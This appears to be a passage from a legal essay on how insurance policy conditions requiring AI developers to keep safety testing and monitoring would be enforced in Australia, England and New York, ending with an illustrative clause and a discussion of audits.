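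The leading case, the High Court of Australia's *Maxwell v Highway Hauliers Pty Ltd* (2014), also involved a missing test. Highway Hauliers ran trucks with two trailers between Australian states. Its policy excluded cover when the driver of such a truck had not scored at least 36 on a psychological test of attitudes to safety, or passed an equivalent test that the insurers had approved. Two trucks had accidents, in June 2004 and April 2005, and neither driver had taken a test. The insurers refused both claims.

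At trial, the insurers conceded that the missing tests could not reasonably be regarded as capable of contributing to the losses from either accident, and that the lapse had not harmed their interests. They argued instead that, because of the form of the clause, the policy had never covered an accident with an untested driver, so there was no claim for section 54 to protect.

The High Court unanimously rejected this argument. It said the section applies whether a policy obliges the insured to keep a vehicle roadworthy, contains a warranty to that effect, excludes periods when the vehicle is unroadworthy, or covers it only while it is roadworthy. "Precisely how the Policy produced that effect is not to the point," the judges wrote. The section does not affect some limits, such as the requirement that the accident happen during the policy period. But an Australian insurer could not avoid the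 section by calling a testing promise an exclusion, as the aircraft insurer did in Wisconsin, or by defining the insured business as the supply of tested models.

Highway Hauliers recovered in full even though it had broken its agreement to use only tested drivers, largely because of what its insurers conceded. An AI insurer would be unlikely to concede that a failure to run cyber tests could not contribute to a cyberattack. Where the breach could not have contributed to the loss, the insurer might still seek a deduction for the higher premium it would have charged for untested models.

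The Federal Court of Australia also applied section 54 to a clause that suspended cover, in *Pantaenius Australia Pty Ltd v Watkins Syndicate 0457 at Lloyds* (2016). A yacht had raced from Fremantle to Bali. One of its two insurance policies suspended all cover from when the yacht cleared Australian customs on departure until it cleared customs on its return. The owner sailed back into Australian waters but hit a reef before reaching Darwin, where he planned to clear customs. The court held that that policy's insurer could not refuse the claim merely because he had not yet cleared customs, and ordered it to contribute 48% of what the other insurer had paid.

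In the invented case, the developer would keep its cover for Losses A, B and C under the section, and the insurer would owe at least $45m, less any deduction for harm to its own interests. For D and E, the developer would have to prove that the missing tests made no difference. The invented averages would not be enough, because they do not rule out that the tests mattered. If the developer had no other evidence, the insurer could refuse to pay the $130m it would owe in Nebraska on the same facts.

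Good evidence about the attack could still help the developer. Suppose its logs show that the attacker stole $30m of data with a password bought from a criminal, and only later used Model M to shut down the hospital's network, causing the other $50m of harm. The insurer would have to pay the $30m. But in the UK, the insurer could argue that a lack of cyber tests generally makes such attacks more likely, and refuse to pay any of the $80m.

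The Australian rule on late notice is also milder. The restaurant that waited a year to report Hannah Archer's illness would probably have kept its cover, reduced by whatever the delay had cost the insurer. Archer would then have had insurance money to claim once the restaurant became insolvent.

The safety exception matters when keeping a strict promise to test every model would endanger people. Suppose criminals are using a flaw in Model K to attack hospitals, and the developer replaces the model overnight with a corrected version that no outside expert has tested. Waiting six weeks for the tests would endanger patients. If the replacement was necessary to protect them, an Australian insurer could not refuse a claim just because the developer had released it untested.

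## What would a workable AI safety condition say?

A workable condition would name a few safeguards, tie each to the kinds of loss it addresses, and give the developer a short time to fix a lapse before it loses cover. US property insurers already treat sprinklers and fire alarms partly this way. The London market's standard clauses on the 2015 Act are a less useful model because they mostly deal with the legal effect of a broken promise rather than what the insured should do during the policy year.

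### What insurers already use

The Insurance Services Office's *Protective Safeguards* (2016) is a standard form that US insurers add to commercial property policies. Its schedule lists each building's safeguards by symbol, such as P-1 for sprinklers and P-9 for any other system the parties describe. The insured must keep the listed safeguards it controls in complete working order, leave automatic systems switched on, and tell the insurer if it knows a safeguard is impaired. The insured need not report a partial sprinkler shutoff caused by a leak or frozen pipe if it can restore full protection within 48 hours.

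A breach affects only claims for fire. PropertyCasualty360 (2016) told a subscriber that, under a similar form, a missing safeguard would not defeat a claim for a leaking roof. But Coombs (2016) notes that some other insurers' endorsements for buildings under construction apply to every cause of loss.

The form is harsh where it applies. The insurer need not pay for a fire if the insured failed to comply "prior to the fire", and that wording does not require the failure to have lasted until the fire or to have made it worse. Faegre Drinker, a law firm, describes an Illinois case in which the owner of an industrial building had capped between three and 19 of its 600 sprinkler heads without telling the insurer. The court let the insurer refuse the claim for a fire and explosion.

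In 2016 the Lloyd's Market Association published 18 model clauses, which it described as "purely illustrative" in its *Insurance Act 2015* bulletin. The best known is LMA5264, the "wraparound clause", which was part of the policy in *Lonham v Scotbeef*. It provides that no term of the policy limits the parties' rights under the Act unless the policy indicates otherwise, and much of the rest of the clause summarises the Act. The Court of Appeal could not see why the clause needed to repeat the Act, but accepted that it makes clear to both sides that the Act applies.

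LMA5264 also has a blank for "critical information", and the insurer's liability is subject to a condition precedent that this information is true when the policy begins. An insurer covering an AI developer could write there that outside experts have tested every model the developer offers. Marsh warned policyholders about such terms because they can bring back the harsh effect of "basis of the contract" clauses. It is uncertain whether the terms work, because *Chitty on Contracts*, a textbook the court quoted, suggests that section 9 presumably stops insurers from turning representations into conditions precedent as well as into warranties. In any case, a statement about the policy's first day would not stop the invented developer from dropping its tests in April.

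The Lloyd's Market Association's *Existing Suite of Insurance Act Clauses* also includes wordings that contract out of sections 10 and 11, either for the whole policy or for a single term. Cooley (2016), the law firm that helped with the drafting, gives unpaid premium as an example of a breach for which an insurer might want the old rule of discharge. An insurer that cared most about the promise of outside testing could use the single-term version for it and leave the rest of the policy under the Act.

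Airmic's *Ten years of the Insurance Act 2015* (2025), a survey of policyholders, suggests that insurers may be moving towards stricter terms by using more conditions precedent. A large developer might still resist such terms. Coombs writes that policies for larger construction projects seldom contain safeguard endorsements, because the owners and contractors already have more advanced safety programmes. A frontier developer could make the same argument, and an insurer with few AI engineers would find it hard to answer.

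### What the developer should promise

With a fixed version of the safety framework, the insurer knows exactly what it is pricing, but the developer must keep to old tests even after better ones appear. A procedure for approving changes avoids that problem if the insurer answers quickly. If the insurer takes two months, the developer has to delay a release or go ahead without knowing whether it has cover.

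The clause in *Lonham* required the insurer's written approval but set no deadline for it. An AI policy should set one. It could treat the insurer's silence as consent, which would protect the developer, but an underwriter could then approve a dangerous change by missing an email. It would be safer to let the developer ask an agreed expert to decide if the insurer doesn't reply in time.

The insurer can attach the text of the safeguards it cares about to the policy and let the developer rewrite the rest of the framework. This also avoids the dispute over whether "maintain version 3" refers to the document or the practices.

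Each safeguard should be a separate promise. One reason comes from *MOK*, and another from American property cases. Anderson Kill, a law firm that writes for policyholders, describes a 2017 federal case in Illinois about a policy that barred fire claims if the insured had failed to maintain "any" protective device. The failed device was a burglar alarm, but the word "any" was broad enough to help the insurer resist a fire claim.

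The policy should also let the insurer count all dropped safeguards together, to stop a developer from weakening several a little at a time.

### What counts as a lapse, and who decides?

An objective trigger, such as releasing a model without running a named test, is easy to apply because a judge can compare the release date with the date on the testers' report. But the developer can satisfy it with a poor test, and a trigger that allows no exceptions can be as strict as the rule about the sprinkler heads. A trigger based on judgement, such as a "materially weaker" safeguard, would catch a developer that kept the test's name but halved its length, though the insurer and the developer would argue after every large loss about whether the safeguard was materially weaker.

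The policy could require the developer to tell the insurer and answer its questions if the safety framework became materially weaker, while only a missing or shortened test would affect cover. A developer that misjudged whether a change was material would then not lose cover for an $80m claim because of that mistake.

Tying a condition to an outside standard makes the trigger more objective, but the insured can then breach the condition even though its safeguard works. In *Brad Whaley, V. Alpine Fire & Safety Systems, Inc* (2025), an unpublished decision of the Court of Appeals of Washington, a restaurant's owners had to keep a kitchen fire system that met two published standards. In September 2019 an inspector found the system "fully operational" but not compliant, partly because it had too few heat detectors. Twelve days later the city gave the owners 30 days to deal with similar faults,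 but they had not done so when a fire broke out 77 days after the notice.

The owners argued that a system which had eventually put out the fire was not impaired. The court replied that the policy defined the safeguard by the two standards, so failing to meet them was enough to make it impaired. In this case the faults probably mattered, since the insurer's investigator thought they had delayed the system and added to the damage. But an AI developer that promised to meet a published testing standard could be in breach even if its own tests found every danger.

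Neither the insurer nor the developer is a good judge of whether a safeguard has lapsed once a large claim arrives. The inspections in *Whaley* were persuasive because people with no stake in the claim had made them before the fire. An AI policy could name an independent expert to decide within two weeks whether a safeguard has lapsed, and a court could correct the decision later. Such an expert would be hard to find, because many people qualified to judge a frontier model's tests work for developers or hope to sell them audits.

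### An illustrative clause

The following wording is illustrative. No insurer is known to use it, and a real policy would need more definitions. It begins with a schedule:

| Safeguard | Kinds of loss it addresses |
|---|---|
| Testing: before releasing a model, the insured obtains a report on its biological and cyber dangers from a tester on the attached list, who follows the attached plan | Biological harm and attacks on computer systems by people using that model |
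| Monitoring: the insured monitors its agents as the attached text describes | Harm that an agent causes by its own actions, including the deletion of data |

1. Each safeguard is a separate promise, and none of them defines the risk as a whole.
2. The insured will send the insurer every new version of its safety framework within 10 days of adopting it. The insurer will answer any request to change a safeguard within 10 days.
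3. A lapse begins when the insured omits a safeguard or changes it without the insurer's written agreement. The insured will notify the insurer within 10 days after its chief executive, head of safety or risk manager learns of the lapse.
4. The insured has 30 days from the same date to repair the lapse. It repairs a missing test by withdrawing the model, or by obtaining the report and correcting any serious danger that the tester found.
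5. Until the repair, the insured bears the first $10m of each loss of the kinds that the safeguard addresses.
6. If the insured misses either deadline, the insurer does not cover losses of those kinds that begin between the missed deadline and the repair, even if the harm continues afterwards.
7. The insurer will still pay in full for a loss that the lapse could not have made more likely.
8. Paragraphs 5 and 6 are the only ways in which a lapse reduces cover.

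In the invented case, the developer would have to send version 4 to its insurer by 11 April. Adopting version 4 would not itself be a lapse, so the insurer would pay Loss B. The insurer would also have nine weeks' warning that the developer might release a model without outside tests.

The lapse would begin on 15 June with the release of Model M. The developer would have until 25 June to notify the insurer and until 15 July to repair the lapse. The insurer would refuse Losses D and E but would pay the copyright claim of 20 July, because testing does not address copyright. It would pay a total of $45m for the year.

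If the attack on the hospital network had come on 1 July, the insurer would have paid $70m of the $80m with notice from the developer and nothing without it. This difference gives the developer a reason to report a lapse promptly, which suspension alone does not.

Thirty days may be too short for tests that take six weeks, so the clause lets the developer withdraw the model instead. The clause could also require a temporary safeguard, but that can fail too. CMS describes *Anders & Kern v CGU*, in which a warehouse owner had to keep a responsible person on site whenever the alarm was out of order. The managing director said he did not feel safe there and left for the night, and burglars broke in. The court enforced the condition even though he had acted reasonably.

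The 30-day grace period is the weakest part of the clause. It suits a developer whose contractor has secretly skipped some tests, but it also lets a developer deliberately release a model before testing it. On the earlier invented figures, a developer that does not test has a 6% chance of a serious attack in a year, or about 0.5% in 30 days. Over those 30 days, the $10m deductible would cost it about $50,000 on average, which is very little to pay for launching a month early. An insurer should therefore refuse the grace period to a developer whose senior staff knew at release that the tests were missing. In the invented case, cover for attacks using Model M would then stop on 15 June.

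The clause also gives senior staff a reason not to learn of lapses. i-law reports a 2009 English appeal in which burglar alarms had been defective without the insured's knowledge, although the policy required it to keep its protections in good order throughout. The parties disputed whether the insurers could still refuse the claim. An AI policy should settle this point in advance, for example by starting the time limit when a named officer would have learned of the lapse from the test records the policy requires.

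If the developer never repairs the lapse, the insurer may want to end the policy, which the clause does not allow. New York law, as published by the New York State Senate, lets insurers cancel certain policies mid-term for a breach of a condition that "substantially and materially increases the hazard insured against". A similar right in the AI policy would protect the insurer if the developer permanently stopped testing, but the insurer should have to give enough notice for the developer to look for other cover.

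### How the clause would fare in England and New York

In England, the clause gives the developer 30 days more cover than section 10 would and limits the suspension to certain losses. The Act lets the parties agree on terms that are better for the insured. Paragraph 8 is meant to stop the insurer from claiming the statutory suspension as well.

Paragraph 7 repeats the test in section 11, so the insurer does not need to contract out of that section or meet the transparency requirements. The $10m deductible also falls under section 11, because the section restricts an insurer's power to "exclude, limit or discharge" its liability. For Loss D, the developer would still have to show that the missing tests could not have made the attack more likely. If a court followed *MOK*, it would consider the whole testing promise but not the monitoring promise. Paragraph 1 cannot bind a judge on whether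 a safeguard defines the risk as a whole, although Marsh advises policyholders to agree with insurers which terms do so.

In New York, the testing promise would probably count as a warranty under section 3106, so the insurer could refuse to pay for Loss D only if the missing tests had materially increased the risk, whatever paragraph 6 provided. The clause itself would protect the claim for Loss C, but the developer should not rely on the statute alone for that result. Barclay Damon's *Appellate Division Dismisses Fire Claim Where Insured Failed to Comply with Policy* reports that a New York appeal court dismissed a claim for a fire because the insured had not kept its burglar alarm fully operational.

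The New York State Senate's text also defines "risk" to include "moral hazards", meaning dangers that arise from the insured's own character or conduct. An insurer could use this definition to argue again that a developer which drops its tests is careless elsewhere, but the clause makes that argument difficult by listing the kinds of loss for each safeguard.

Section 3106 prevents a harmless breach from defeating recovery, but a court might decide that the section does not apply to a higher deductible, which only reduces recovery. The duty to report a lapse might also fall outside the section if a court thought that reporting does not lower the risk. The section's exception for notice would not settle this, since it covers notice given after a loss.

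### When the insurer loses the right to object

Developers often publish changes to their safety frameworks, so an insurer may know about a change months before a claim. Suppose the insurer reads version 4 in May, says nothing, collects an instalment of premium in July, and then refuses to pay for the August attack. The developer would argue waiver or estoppel. Waiver means that the insurer knowingly gave up its right to rely on the breach. Estoppel stops a party from going back on a clear statement, made in words or conduct, after someone else has relied on it.

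English courts are reluctant to infer waiver or estoppel from an insurer's silence. In *Kosmar Villa Holidays v Trustees of Syndicate 1243* (2008), a tour operator took more than a year to tell its liability insurers about a customer who had been paralysed in a diving accident. The insurers dealt with the claim for a few weeks before objecting to the late notice. The trial judge held that they had given up the objection, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. Because the notice term was a condition precedent, the breach automatically released the insurers from liability for the claim. The tour operator therefore had to prove estoppel, and it could not.

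Section 10 lets an insurer waive a breach of warranty but does not define waiver. Suspension is also automatic, so an English court would probably look for much the same proof as in *Kosmar*. Accepting the July premium would be weak evidence of waiver, because the policy continues during a suspension and the developer still owes the premium. An email from the insurer's engineer approving version 4 would be much stronger evidence, especially if the developer released Model M because of it.

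American insurers run a greater risk when they accept premium after learning of a ground for undoing the policy. They can also have trouble if they change their reasons for refusing a claim. In *Whaley*, the owners relied on the "mend the hold" doctrine, which bars an insurer from changing its ground of refusal once litigation has begun. The Court of Appeals of Washington rejected the argument on the facts, because the insurer's original letter had quoted the exclusions it later used in court. An AI insurer would find the argument harder to defeat if it refused Loss D for late notice and mentioned the missing tests only after the developer sued.

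Insurers usually protect themselves with a reservation of rights, a letter in which the insurer agrees to investigate a claim or pay for the developer's defence but keeps the right to refuse payment later. Columbia Casualty reserved its rights before it funded Cottage Health's settlement. A useful letter identifies the safeguard, the date of the suspected lapse and the claims it may affect, because a vague warning attached to every email gives the developer little idea of what to repair.

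Reserving rights can create a conflict if the insurer also chooses the developer's lawyer. While defending Loss D, that lawyer may learn why the developer dropped the tests, which the insurer could use to dispute coverage. In some conflicts of this kind, California requires the insurer to pay for an independent lawyer.

The policy can reduce these disputes by stating that the insurer does not accept a lapse merely by taking premium or handling a claim. It should also require the insurer to reply to each notice within a fixed time, either accepting the change or reserving its rights. Otherwise the insurer could wait to see whether a loss occurred before responding.

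### Checking what the developer does

An outside audit can confirm that the developer has a rule requiring tests, a committee that approves releases, and minutes of the committee's meetings. None of this shows that anyone tested Model M. In *Whaley*, the policy required an independent contractor to service the fire system twice a year, but service records showed three visits between 2017 and the fire in December 2019. The policy also called for professional cleaning, and the owners admitted that a tenant had cleaned up the grease.

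An AI auditor should do the same kind of comparison. It could match each release on the developer's full list, including updates and models available only to selected customers, with a dated report, the tester's invoice and the raw results. It should get the reports directly from the testers and check that they examined the version that went on sale, since a developer can change a model after its tests.

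Inspectors can be too lenient. A fire marshal in *Whaley* described a continuing local problem with contractors who gave a "yellow tag", meaning operational but not compliant, to systems that deserved a red one. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a similar reason to be lenient. The insurer could choose the auditor instead, but then the developer would worry that the report would be written to justify refusing a claim.

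Full access to test results would help the insurer, but results about biological weapons or unknown software flaws are dangerous to circulate. An engineer bound by confidentiality could read them at the developer's offices and report to the insurer only whether the promised tests took place and whether the developer acted on the results.

An insurer may prefer not to learn of a lapse, so the policy should set dates for the checks and state what happens if one is missed. The National Law Review describes an English case in which a policy clause required inspections and the policyholder had gone five years without one. The judge saw signs that the clause suspended cover until an inspection took place. An AI policy could likewise suspend cover after a missed audit, but only for the losses that the unaudited safeguard addresses.

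Audits also depend on the developer's staff knowing what to show the auditor. In his interview with Help Net Security, Halbreich advises risk managers to start several months before renewal, ask each product team what it is running, and include products that may appear in the coming year. He also suggests limiting a risk manager's signed statement to what that person knows. This is reasonable for the person signing, but it gives the insurer little assurance if the manager has never spoken to the team that released Model M. The insurer could ask the head of each release team to sign a statement about the tests on that team's models, and have the auditor check a sample of those statements against the testers' records.
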